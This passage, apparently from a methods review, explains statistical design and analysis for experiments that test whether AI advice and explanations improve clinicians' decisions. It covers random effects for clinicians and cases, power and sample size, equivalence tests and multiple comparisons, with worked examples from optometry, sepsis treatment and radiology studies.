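The equation leaves out one plausible effect, that a particular clinician may be unusually good or bad with a particular case. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Raters' individual reactions to particular faces accounted for 33% of the variance, more than differences between faces (26%) or between raters (15%). When each clinician judges each case only once, the effect of a particular clinician and case pairing cannot be distinguished from noise.

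Researchers disagree about how many random effects to include. According to *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, leaving out a_ik and b_jk when the effect of a condition varies produces too many false positives. Including them when the variation is tiny can make real effects harder to detect, and the software may fail to reach a solution. Judd and colleagues generally favour including every term the design can support, and dropping higher-order interactions if estimation fails. They also warn against software settings that treat each participant's cases as if nobody else had seen them, because this ignores the differences between cases.

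### The variance of a difference between conditions

A simpler model on the scale of probabilities shows what the case-by-condition term does. Suppose that *N* clinicians each judge *m* cases in every condition, that there are *M* cases altogether, and that each case appears equally often in every condition. Ignore position, and let the random effects be independent, with variances σ²_a for clinician-by-condition effects, σ²_b for case-by-condition effects and σ²_e for the noise in a single decision. Average accuracy in condition *k* is then the sum of

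- the true average for that condition
- the average of the *N* clinicians' skill and of the *M* cases' easiness
- the average of *N* values of a_ik, with variance σ²_a/*N*
- the average of *M* values of b_jk, with variance σ²_b/*M*
- the average of *Nm* values of the noise, with variance σ²_e/(*Nm*).

Now subtract the average for another condition. Skill and easiness cancel, because both conditions have the same clinicians and the same cases. The last three parts are different in each condition, so their variances add:

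variance of the difference = 2σ²_a/*N* + 2σ²_b/*M* + 2σ²_e/(*Nm*).

For two conditions, this matches Judd and colleagues' formula for a counterbalanced design. The middle part contains the number of cases but not the number of clinicians, so recruiting more clinicians cannot reduce it.

Suppose the benefit of a condition has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between clinicians and 10 between cases. Suppose also that σ²_e is 0.18, which is plausible for decisions that are right about 60% of the time. Each clinician makes 20 decisions, five per condition. The three middle columns below are in squared percentage points.

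| Clinicians | Cases | Clinician part | Case part | Noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 20 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 4.3 points |
| 174 | 20 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 points |
| 870 | 20 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 points |
| 87 | 80 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 3.4 points |

With 20 cases, the standard error cannot fall below √10, or 3.2 points. Using 80 cases with the original 87 clinicians would reduce it nearly as much as recruiting ten times as many clinicians. The researcher could divide the clinicians into four groups and give each group a different 20 cases, so no clinician would have to make more decisions. Judd and colleagues recommend this kind of design when each response takes a lot of effort.

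Judd and colleagues also show that an experiment's chance of detecting a real effect can level off well below 100% as participants are added, if the cases are few or very varied. Researchers often use many participants and few cases when the opposite would be better. In one meta-analysis they cite, the average study had 80 participants and 12 targets (the things participants judge).

#### Leaving the cases out

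An analysis that leaves out the case part would put the standard error at 3.0 points with 87 clinicians and 0.9 with 870. Suppose that two displays are equally good for patients in general. Because of the particular 20 patients in the experiment, this analysis would still find a significant difference about 18% of the time with 87 clinicians and 58% of the time with 870. The larger experiment is more likely to mislead, because it measures the peculiarities of its 20 patients more precisely. (Tests on clinicians' averages would do somewhat better than this, since each clinician gets a different deal of easy and hard cases and the averages pick up some of that variation. Their error rates would still be far above 5%.)

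Such tests are valid for a narrower question:

| Treated as a sample | Who and what the conclusion covers |
|---|---|
| Clinicians only | Other clinicians judging these same cases |
| Cases only | These same clinicians judging other cases |
| Both | Other clinicians judging other cases |

The tests by Gomez and colleagues belong in the first row. They support the conclusion that other optometrists would also do better with AI advice on these 20 patients. With the invented variances above, the 9.1-point gain from AI would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The gain would be 2.6 times as large as that, so it would probably hold for similar patients too. The 4-point gap between the score and bare advice would be smaller than its standard error.

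### Multi-reader multi-case analysis in radiology

In radiology, a *multi-reader multi-case* study is an experiment in which several readers judge the same set of images. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives the usual size as four to ten radiologists, with 25 to 100 patients with the disease and as many without it. The outcome is often the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with the disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half.

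An AUC describes a whole set of cases, so researchers cannot simply add a term for each case. The *Obuchowski–Rockette method* deals with the cases through the errors instead. As Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain, it starts from one AUC per reader in each condition:

AUC_ik = μ + β_k + u_i + a_ik + ε_ik

The errors ε_ik are correlated because all the readers saw the same patients. The method distinguishes three covariances: Cov₁ for the same reader in different conditions, Cov₂ for different readers in the same condition, and Cov₃ for different readers in different conditions. One way to estimate them is the jackknife, which recomputes the AUCs with one patient left out at a time and measures how they vary together.

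Suppose that the patients in a study happen to suit one of the two conditions. All the readers' AUCs in that condition then rise together, and Cov₂ is larger than Cov₃. With *r* readers, the variance of the difference between two conditions is

(2/*r*) × [σ²_a + σ²_ε − Cov₁ + (*r* − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)].

As the number of readers grows, this approaches 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃), which corresponds to the case part of the earlier formula. If the researcher treats the cases as fixed, the method reduces to a repeated-measures ANOVA or, with two conditions, a paired *t*-test.

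Hillis and Schartz illustrate the method with five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients. The average AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897, a difference of 0.044 with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.088 (*p* = 0.052). The published covariances imply that even with an unlimited number of radiologists reading these patients' scans, the standard error would be about 0.014, compared with roughly 0.02 in the study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 with five readers, a new study would need 213 patients if its conclusions were to generalise to both readers and patients, 166 if they covered only the patients in the study, and 126 if they covered only the readers.

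The case part, Cov₂ − Cov₃, was 13% of the error variance in the MRI study, but it lay between −2% and 1.4% in 20 comparisons cited by Hillis and Schartz. Those 20 all came from two original datasets. The case part may be small when two similar kinds of image help with much the same patients. An AI system that is right about some patients and wrong about others seems more likely to produce effects that vary from case to case, so researchers should estimate this part rather than assume that it is small.

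Studies of AI assistance already use the multi-reader method, though not always for every outcome. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* treated readers and cases as random when comparing AUCs and used mixed models for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. It found a modest improvement in AUC and no significant change in accuracy. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* used the multi-reader method for AUC, sensitivity and specificity, but Mann–Whitney tests for accuracy, confidence and time. A Mann–Whitney test assumes two independent groups and ignores the pairing of readers and cases, so the study's *p*-value for accuracy doesn't support generalising to other readers and cases in the way its *p*-value for sensitivity does.

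### An application to sepsis treatment

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) included both physicians and cases in their analysis. They asked 228 critical care physicians in the United States how to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each physician judged four of six difficult cases and could then judge the other two. For each case, physicians chose from 14 to 16 plans that combined intravenous fluids or diuretics with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every plan from 1 to 7 without seeing the AI's output, and the researchers counted the top-rated plans for each case as optimal.

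Each physician received one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The software withheld the advice for one randomly chosen case per physician, so the physician decided that case unaided. A real model generated the advice by looking up how 100 similar patients fared under each treatment. In records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original clinicians' decisions, but this advantage was significantly smaller in two of the four groups of complex patients the researchers examined. The researchers chose complex cases for the experiment because physicians need the most help with these.

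The researchers fitted a mixed logistic model with a fixed effect for condition and random effects for physician and case. The *p*-values below are adjusted for multiple comparisons.

| Condition | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice | Odds ratio against unaided (95% interval) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 47.1% | – | – | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10–2.58) | 0.077 |
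| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72–1.63) | 0.98 |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54–1.22) | 0.74 |

No kind of advice was significantly better than none. The interval for the recommended treatment excludes 1 although the *p*-value is above 0.05, presumably because only the *p*-value was corrected. The only significant difference between two kinds of advice was that physicians did better with a recommended treatment than with options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, *p* = 0.002).

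The raw percentages for those two groups give an odds ratio of only 1.7. The model's figure is higher mainly because it describes the change for a given physician and case. Pooling physicians and cases with very different chances of success pulls an odds ratio towards 1, so odds ratios from mixed models are not directly comparable with those from raw percentages.

Physicians who saw a recommended treatment did far better than the advice. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% unaided, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. But they adjusted the advice selectively. When it was poor, the share of plans one step away from it rose from 25.5% unaided to 38.8%. When it was good, that share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. Sivaraman and colleagues call this *advice adaptation* and suggest that a simple but surprising recommendation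 prompted physicians to reconsider the patient. Several physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder.

This explanation came from an exploratory analysis, and the number of physicians makes its evidence about patients look stronger than it is. Each case had either good or poor advice, so the comparison is between two groups drawn from only six cases. With poor advice, the odds that a plan was optimal were 48 times higher for plans one step away than for plans further away, but that ratio partly reflects where the best plan happened to lie in a few cases.

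The main result has a similar weakness. Sivaraman and colleagues report a random effect for each case but no case-by-condition effect, although the quality of the advice clearly varied from case to case. With six cases, the case part of the variance is 2σ²_b/6, where σ_b is the standard deviation between cases of the benefit of an advice type. If σ_b were 10 percentage points, the standard error could not fall below 5.8 points. The gap of 13.4 points between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid would then be at most 2.3 standard errors, and significance with six cases requires about 2.6. If σ_b were 5 points, the gap would easily be significant. The preregistered analysis, which used the full 7-point ratings, also gave weaker evidence for the same difference (odds ratio 1.46, *p* = 0.049).

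The responses and code are public, so other researchers can add the missing term, though six cases will give only a rough estimate of its variance. A larger pool of cases would help more. If each physician had still judged four to six cases, but from a pool of 30, the minimum standard error in this example would have been 2.6 points instead of 5.8. The five specialists, who rated 88 treatment plans for the six cases, would have had to rate about 440.

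## What a small sample of clinicians can and cannot show

A sample of 87 optometrists is large for this kind of research. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites an earlier count of user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. The median study had 20 participants, and three-quarters had 46 or fewer. But 87 clinicians were still too few to show whether advice with a list of influential features is better than advice alone.

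### How precise the optometrist comparison was

Average accuracy was 0.58 with advice alone and 0.60 with the feature list, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.16. Gomez and colleagues do not report the correlation between optometrists' two scores. If the scores were uncorrelated, their difference would have a standard deviation of √(0.22² + 0.16²) = 0.272 and a standard error of 0.272/√87 = 0.029. The 95% interval for the 2-point gain would then run from about −4 to +8 percentage points.

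The smallest observed difference that could have reached significance is 1.96 × 2.9, or 5.7 points. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends calculating this *critical effect size* and asking whether an effect that large is plausible. *Power* is the probability that an experiment finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be (1.96 + 0.84) × 2.9, or about 8 points. Advice alone raised accuracy by only 7 points, so the experiment could reliably detect an explanation's benefit only if the explanation added more than the advice did.

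To detect a true difference of 3 points with 80% power, at five cases per condition, researchers would need

(2.8 × 0.272 / 0.03)² ≈ 645 clinicians.

A correlation of 0.2 between the two scores would reduce this to about 520. If the standard deviation with the feature list was really 0.21, as the published confidence interval implies, the number rises to about 805.

These figures concern the same 20 patients. If the list's benefit also varied between patients with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the invented example, the interval for similar patients would be about −6 to +10. Even with an unlimited number of optometrists, a study of those 20 patients would then have only a 16% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

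### More cases per clinician

Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, show how the number of trials per person affects precision. The standard deviation between people's average scores is

σ_s = √(σ_b² + σ_w²/*k*),

where σ_b is the true variation between people, σ_w is the noise in a single trial and *k* is the number of trials. For the difference between two displays, σ_b describes how much clinicians' true gains vary. More cases reduce the noise but leave this variation unchanged.

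The published results do not show how much of the 0.272 is noise, so the table gives the number of clinicians needed to detect 3 points under two assumptions about that share. The numbers are rounded to the nearest five and apply only if researchers also use enough different patients.

| Cases per condition | True gains have a standard deviation of 7 points | True gains have a standard deviation of 15 points |
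|---|---|---|
| 5 | 645 | 645 |
| 10 | 345 | 420 |
| 20 | 195 | 310 |
| 50 | 105 | 240 |
| 100 | 75 | 220 |
| No limit | 45 | 195 |

Increasing the number of cases per clinician from five to 20 at least halves the number of clinicians needed. If true gains vary widely between clinicians, going from 50 to 100 cases hardly reduces it. Baker and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from a card game in which 504 people repeatedly chose between good and bad decks. Increasing the number of choices per person from five to 40 cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200, but a further increase to 100 choices made little difference.

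Longer sessions may tire clinicians or change how they work. Twenty cases in each of four conditions would take 60 to 80 minutes at the optometrists' pace. The card players learned during the session, moving from mostly bad decks to mostly good ones. When Baker and colleagues kept the choices in order, power fell to almost zero at around 60 choices because the early and late behaviour cancelled out.

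More cases cannot make up for very few readers. In the MRI example from Hillis and Schartz, six radiologists would need 170 patients to detect a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve, but three would not be enough even with 2,000 patients. Hillis and Schartz advise using at least four readers to draw conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, they suggest limiting the conclusions to the readers in the study. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* is the plan for a study of fractures in which 18 readers and 500 X-rays are expected to give 85% power to detect a 10% difference in accuracy between reading with and without AI. That calculation uses variances from the team's earlier study of collapsed lungs, so it depends on the two tasks being similar.

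### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant result may mean that there is no difference, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Researchers often overlook the second possibility. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result.

An *equivalence test* can show that a difference is too small to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. Researchers choose a margin before they see the data. They run two one-sided tests, one against a difference at or below the negative margin and one against a difference at or above the positive margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the true difference probably lies between the margins. Running both tests is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the margins.

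Suppose Gomez and colleagues had chosen a margin of 5 points for the feature list against bare advice. The two test statistics would be

- (2 + 5)/2.9 = 2.4, with *p* = 0.009
- (2 − 5)/2.9 = −1.0, with *p* = 0.15.

The first test rules out a loss of 5 points or more, but the second does not rule out a gain of 5 points or more. The 90% interval, from −2.8 to +6.8, includes both zero and the upper margin of +5. The feature list is therefore neither significantly different from bare advice nor statistically equivalent to it, a result Lakens calls undetermined.

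If the two displays were truly equal, researchers would need about 255 optometrists for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, and about 705 for a margin of 3 points. If the list truly helped by 2 points, they would need about 510 for the 5-point margin.

The margin should reflect what matters to patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients start to report feeling slightly better after a change of 9 millimetres. Referral accuracy has no established threshold. When researchers have no practical or theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their sample can test with adequate power. For 87 optometrists, that would be about 8.5 points, which is more than the entire benefit of advice without an explanation. Researchers using that margin could therefore conclude that a useful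 explanation was equivalent to no explanation.

A hospital may need only a one-sided test. If it wants to drop explanations because they slow clinicians down, it needs to know that advice without them is not much worse, but it doesn't need to rule out that such advice is better.

### One wrong recommendation per condition

The strongest sign that the feature list did harm is that 80 optometrists accepted wrong advice when they saw it, compared with 67 when they saw no explanation. Each optometrist gave one yes-or-no result per condition, so the appropriate test compares each person's two results.

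Gomez and colleagues do not report how those pairs of results fell out, but their statistics allow an estimate. With totals of 67, 80 and (for the score) 74, the Friedman statistic equals 254 divided by the number of optometrists who did not respond in the same way in all three conditions. The reported value of 10.2 implies that there were 25 of them. The *p*-value for the feature list against bare advice then fits the following table best:

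| | Accepted wrong advice without an explanation | Rejected it without an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice with the feature list | 62 | 18 |
| Rejected it with the feature list | 5 | 2 |

The *McNemar test* uses only the people whose two results differ. If the displays had the same effect, each of these 23 optometrists' results would be equally likely to differ in either direction. The test statistic is (18 − 5)/√(18 + 5) = 2.71, which gives *p* = 0.007, or 0.02 after the Holm correction for three comparisons. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 25.

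The exact version of this test adds up coin-toss probabilities and gives *p* = 0.011 for the optometrists. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found this version too cautious, with a false positive rate barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed result from the one-sided *p*-value before doubling it. Its false positive rate never exceeded the intended 5% in their 9,595 scenarios, and it gives *p* = 0.007 for the same data.

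A few different decisions could still change the conclusion. If three of the 18 had rejected the wrong advice that came with the list, the corrected *p*-value would be about 0.08. The pairing is also incomplete, because each optometrist saw a different patient in each condition and only four patients had wrong predictions. Showing each optometrist more wrong recommendations would help, but researchers would then have to compare rates or use a mixed model, because the McNemar test allows only one pair of results per person.

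### Exaggerated effects

Statistically significant estimates from small experiments tend to be too large. Suppose the feature list truly adds 2 points. An experiment as precise as this one would produce a significant difference only about one time in ten, because chance would have to push the estimate to at least 5.7 points. The significant estimates would average about 7 points, 3.5 times the true effect, and 4% of them would point in the wrong direction.

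Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call an exaggerated effect a Type M (magnitude) error and a reversed one a Type S (sign) error. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) reports Gelman and Carlin's example of a study with 6% power, in which significant results exaggerate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and 24% of them have the wrong sign.

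Such low power is common. van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, analysed 23,747 medical trials and estimated that the median trial had 13% power to detect its true effect. A significant result is on average 2.9 times too large at that power, and 1.55 times too large at 41% power. Many treatments worked less well than researchers had hoped, so they do not conclude that most trials were badly planned. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) found that reported effects in that field were also larger where power was lower.

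An exaggerated estimate can also make the next experiment too small. A researcher who trusts a 7-point gain would recruit about 120 clinicians to confirm it. If the true gain is 2 points, the new experiment has a 13% chance of a significant result. If the result is not significant, people may conclude that the clinicians or settings differed, when in fact the first estimate was too high.

One remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves an estimate towards zero. Van Zwet and colleagues base the amount of shrinkage on the results of all the trials in their database. They acknowledge that some statisticians will object to treating one trial as interchangeable with thousands of others. That objection is stronger for experiments on explanations than for drug trials. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two error measures are of limited use for designing studies or interpreting results,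 and that the critical effect size or estimates adjusted for bias are better.

The 15-point gap in accepting wrong advice also drew attention because it was statistically significant, so the true gap is probably smaller.

### Many outcomes

Gomez and colleagues tested 14 outcomes, of which seven were measures of behaviour and seven were ratings. They applied the Holm correction to pairs of conditions within each outcome, but not across outcomes. If no condition had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant overall result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Many of the outcomes overlap, so the actual chance is probably lower, but still well above 5%.

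Nine of the 14 overall tests were significant. If the Holm correction is applied to all 14, only the tests for accuracy, time and over-called urgency remain significant. Agreement with wrong advice is no longer significant, because its *p*-value of 0.006 is above the required 0.0045. The distance from the advice and all the ratings also lose significance. The significant differences in accuracy and over-calling were between AI support and working unaided. The only remaining finding about explanations is that they took longer to use than advice alone.

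This correction is strict, and an effect that fails it may still be real. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) notes that corrections lower power, so the results that reach significance are more exaggerated. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by naming one main outcome in advance. Gomez and colleagues instead predicted that explanations would improve the "decision-making experience", which they measured with several ratings. They judged the prediction partly correct because two of those ratings were higher with the score.

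Researchers who need several main tests should allow for them when choosing the sample size. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) lowered its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017 before calculating that it needed 230 participants. A threshold of 0.017 requires about a third more participants than 0.05. Holm's strictest threshold for six comparisons, 0.008, requires about 54% more than 0.05, which would raise the number of clinicians from 645 to almost 1,000.

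### Subgroups by seniority

Researchers often want to know whether explanations help junior clinicians more than senior ones. Of the 87 optometrists, 45 had completed a residency and 42 had not. The difference between the two groups' gains from the feature list would have a standard error of

0.272 × √(1/45 + 1/42) = 0.058,

twice that of the overall gain. The groups' true gains would have to differ by about 16 points for 80% power.

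A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the first group gained more. In the 2023 X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, arrows raised the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 points (*p* = 0.042) and that of radiologists by 3.4 points (*p* = 0.12). The *p*-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.2 points. The 2.3-point difference between the gains has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the experiment provides almost no evidence that arrows helped one group more.

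The groups in radiology studies can be very small. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* had 17 readers: four consultants, four senior residents and nine residents. It justified these numbers partly with Hillis and Schartz's advice to use at least four readers. But that advice sets a minimum for a whole study and does not make comparisons between groups of four precise. With four readers, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between readers runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate.

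### Models that fail and corrections for small samples

The mixed models that account for clinicians and cases estimate how much an effect varies between clinicians. With few clinicians, this estimate is often exactly zero even when the true variation is not, a result called a *singular fit*. Yes-or-no outcomes can also lead to *separation*. For example, if every clinician is right in one condition, the estimated odds of being right in that condition become infinite.

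Deleting a random-effect term to get a model to work amounts to assuming that the term's variance is zero. *Cluster randomized crossover trials with very few clusters but multiple periods* (2026) simulated trials in which a few hospitals or clinics switch repeatedly between treatments, much as clinicians switch between conditions. Models with a separate random effect for each cluster in each period generally protected best against both false positives and overly narrow intervals.

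Even a model that fits can understate the uncertainty in its estimates. *Generalised Linear Mixed Model Specification, Analysis, Fitting, and Optimal Design in R* (2023) explains that the usual standard errors treat the estimated variances as if they were known, and are also biased. The Satterthwaite method compensates by using a *t*-distribution with fewer degrees of freedom, which has wider tails. The Kenward–Roger method does this and also enlarges the standard errors, sometimes by too much in very small samples.

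A paired t-test on ten clinicians has nine degrees of freedom, so the statistic has to exceed 2.26 instead of 1.96 to be significant at the 5% level. A researcher who used 1.96 would get false positives about 8% of the time.

Neither correction fully solves the problem. The 2026 simulations left both out because they were slow and numerically unstable when the fit was singular or nearly so. According to that study, yes-or-no outcomes may cause more trouble than the continuous ones it tested. *Evaluating tests for cluster-randomized trials with few clusters* (2022) cites earlier work in which Kenward–Roger performed relatively well but still gave too many false positives. A simpler rule called "between-within", which bases the degrees of freedom on the number of clusters, had performed well for both continuous and yes-or-no outcomes. The choice is even harder for comparisons between subgroups,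 because nobody had systematically studied such corrections where the correlation within clusters differs between subgroups, as *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects* (2024) notes.

#### Permutation tests

A *permutation test* avoids fitting a model. Suppose six clinicians gain 10, 8, 6, 5, 3 and −2 points from an explanation, a total of 30. If the explanation made no difference, each clinician's two scores could equally well have come from the opposite conditions, which would reverse the sign of the gain. Six clinicians have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of signs. Two give a total of at least +30 and two give −30 or less, so *p* = 4/64, or about 0.06.

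With five clinicians, the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so no result could be significant at the 5% level. With ten, it is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

A permutation test must swap only the conditions that the experiment randomised. In the glaucoma experiment, researchers could swap the three AI conditions but not the unaided condition, which always came first. Like tests on clinicians' averages, this kind of permutation test gives results that apply only to the patients in the experiment.

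### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a *prior*, a statement of which effects were plausible beforehand. Suppose that, before the glaucoma experiment, a researcher expected the feature list's effect on accuracy to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Combining this prior with the observed gain of 2 points (standard error 2.9) gives an estimate of 1 point, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +5.

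The researcher can then state the probability that the effect is small. The probability that it is within 3 points of zero was 68% before the experiment and is 80% afterwards. This is easier to interpret than a non-significant *p*-value, but most of the certainty came from the prior. With a very wide prior, the probability would be about 60%. Researchers should therefore report results for several priors. Priors can also stop variance estimates from collapsing to zero, which makes complicated models easier to fit.

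Bayesian methods still need enough data. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) used simulations to estimate how often, with 25 participants, the whole 95% interval for an effect would lie above the range its researchers considered negligible. For the number of errors in a difficult task, this happened in 41% of simulated samples.

### Planning by simulation

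Simple formulas cannot handle every combination of clinicians, cases and conditions, so researchers can test a planned experiment on a computer:

1. Choose the design, the smallest effect worth detecting and plausible variances for clinicians, cases and noise.
2. Generate artificial decisions from these assumptions.
3. Analyse them exactly as planned for the real data.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the result is significant, which gives the power.
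5. Set the effect to zero and repeat, to check that false positives stay near 5%.

The simulation also shows how often the model fails to fit, while the design can still change.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fit a mixed model to data from a 57-person pilot, then replaced the estimated effect sizes with target values. This kept the pilot's information about variation without relying on its effect sizes, which may have been exaggerated. Simulations from the adjusted model showed more than 80% power with 300 participants, and the final sample had 304.

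A sample-size calculation has to be based on the comparison of interest, because a sample large enough for an overall test can be far too small to compare two kinds of explanation. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* calculated that about 37 people are enough to detect a Kendall's *W* of 0.10 across four conditions. The effect on the optometrists' accuracy was close to that (0.09), and the overall test was clearly significant. But *W* summarises all four conditions, and most of the effect came from the difference between having AI advice and having none.

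### Volunteers and identity checks

None of these calculations accounts for an unrepresentative sample. If volunteers respond to AI advice differently from their colleagues, recruiting more volunteers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

Online experiments may also attract people who are not clinicians. Suppose one in ten participants guesses at random without AI advice and copies the AI when it is available. These participants would be right 33% of the time unaided and 80% of the time with the optometrists' AI. If the real clinicians gained 5 percentage points from AI, the measured gain would be about 9 points. The screening question and exclusion rules in the glaucoma experiment might not catch such people, though nothing suggests that any took part. Checking professional registration numbers or sending personal links to work email addresses would protect better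 against this problem.

Excluding inattentive participants can bias the results. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) planned for 85 people in each of four groups but excluded 209 of the 551 it recruited for its second study. Of the 196 who failed an attention check, 130 were in the group without AI support. The researchers suggest that this group wasn't used to seeing text on the screen and overlooked the instructions hidden in it. The unaided participants who remained may have been unusually careful, which would make AI look less useful. A within-subject design reduces this risk because excluding a participant removes their results from every condition.

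### What ten or so clinicians can show

A problem that affects one clinician in five has an 89% chance of appearing at least once among ten clinicians. Small studies are therefore good at finding such problems but poor at measuring how common they are. If two of the ten have the problem, the 95% confidence interval for its frequency runs from 3% to 56%.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a small sample to study how clinicians use information from AI in their reasoning. They observed six intensive care teams on rounds, then asked 25 fellows (physicians in specialist training) to think aloud while planning treatment for four patients with sepsis. Each fellow assessed one patient without AI and the other three with a different AI display each, from a set of seven. The displays combined eight kinds of information, such as a risk estimate, a recommended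 plan, or what other clinicians had done for similar patients.

The design was *partially crossed*, meaning each display appeared with only two of the four patients. Spreading the fellows' 100 decisions over every combination of patient and display, including no AI, would have left about three decisions for each. Restricting the displays gave five or six for each combination used, which is enough to notice a recurring line of thought but far too few to compare accuracy. If three of six fellows choose a treatment, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 12% to 88%. Displays shown with different patients are also hard to compare, and for each display the researchers chose the two patients for whom the model could fill it most completely.

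One patient was a man in his seventies who had received a lot of fluid. Every AI display for him mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics, compared with one of the six without AI. Despite the large gap, an exact test gives *p* = 0.07. The fellows' comments are better evidence of what happened. One said, "I wouldn't necessarily have thought about [diuretics] unless the respiratory status worsened." This shows that mentioning a treatment can lead a physician to consider it, but not how often this would happen or whether patients would benefit.

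The fellows' comments also suggest which explanations deserve a larger test. One display listed the features a patient shared with similar patients, much as a feature attribution would, along with the patient's unusual features. The unusual features sometimes led fellows to go back and check a conflicting finding, but Sivaraman and colleagues saw no influence from the shared ones. Fellows made only 10 to 12 decisions with this display, though, so shared features could influence about a quarter of decisions even if none of those in the study were affected.

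The researchers did not try to measure whether any display improved decisions. To measure this, they suggest experiments that start with one complete AI system and remove one kind of information at a time. In their own study, many fellows found some of the four patients straightforward, although the researchers had chosen all four for their complexity. The suggested experiments would need to solve this problem first.

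## Clinician experiments with explanations of patient measurements

Many clinical prediction models use a patient's measurements and records, such as blood tests, vital signs and past diagnoses. Experiments with these models have produced conflicting results on whether an explanation makes clinicians follow the advice more closely. Only a few can show whether an explanation improves their decisions.

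### Acceptance of advice

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three versions of an AI system's advice with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. One version gave only the result, another added SHAP, and the third added SHAP and a written clinical interpretation. The clinicians made decisions before and after seeing the advice, with six written cases for each version in a counterbalanced design. The main outcome was weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

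| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| All (approximate) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | |

The published averages imply that the sample had 11 faculty members, nine fellows and 43 residents, and the last row weights the groups accordingly. The faculty were the most sceptical of the result without an explanation and changed the most when they saw one. But there were only 11 of them, so the 95% interval for their first figure runs from about 0.12 to 0.56, which includes the residents' average. The sample is too small to show that senior clinicians need explanations more than junior ones.

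The explanations hardly changed how closely clinicians in surgical departments followed the advice. Their weight of advice was 0.48 with the result only, 0.50 with SHAP and 0.58 with the clinical interpretation (*p* = 0.67). In emergency departments, the weight rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and then 0.83. Yet the surgical group's ratings of trust and satisfaction rose significantly with each addition. Part of the rise in satisfaction was inevitable, because the questionnaire asked clinicians how satisfied they were with an explanation even when they had seen only a result.

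Each version contained everything in the previous one. The full version did better than SHAP alone, but nobody saw the written clinical interpretation without SHAP, so the experiment can't show whether the SHAP values contributed to the full version's success. A fourth version with the result and the written interpretation, but no SHAP values, would have answered this.

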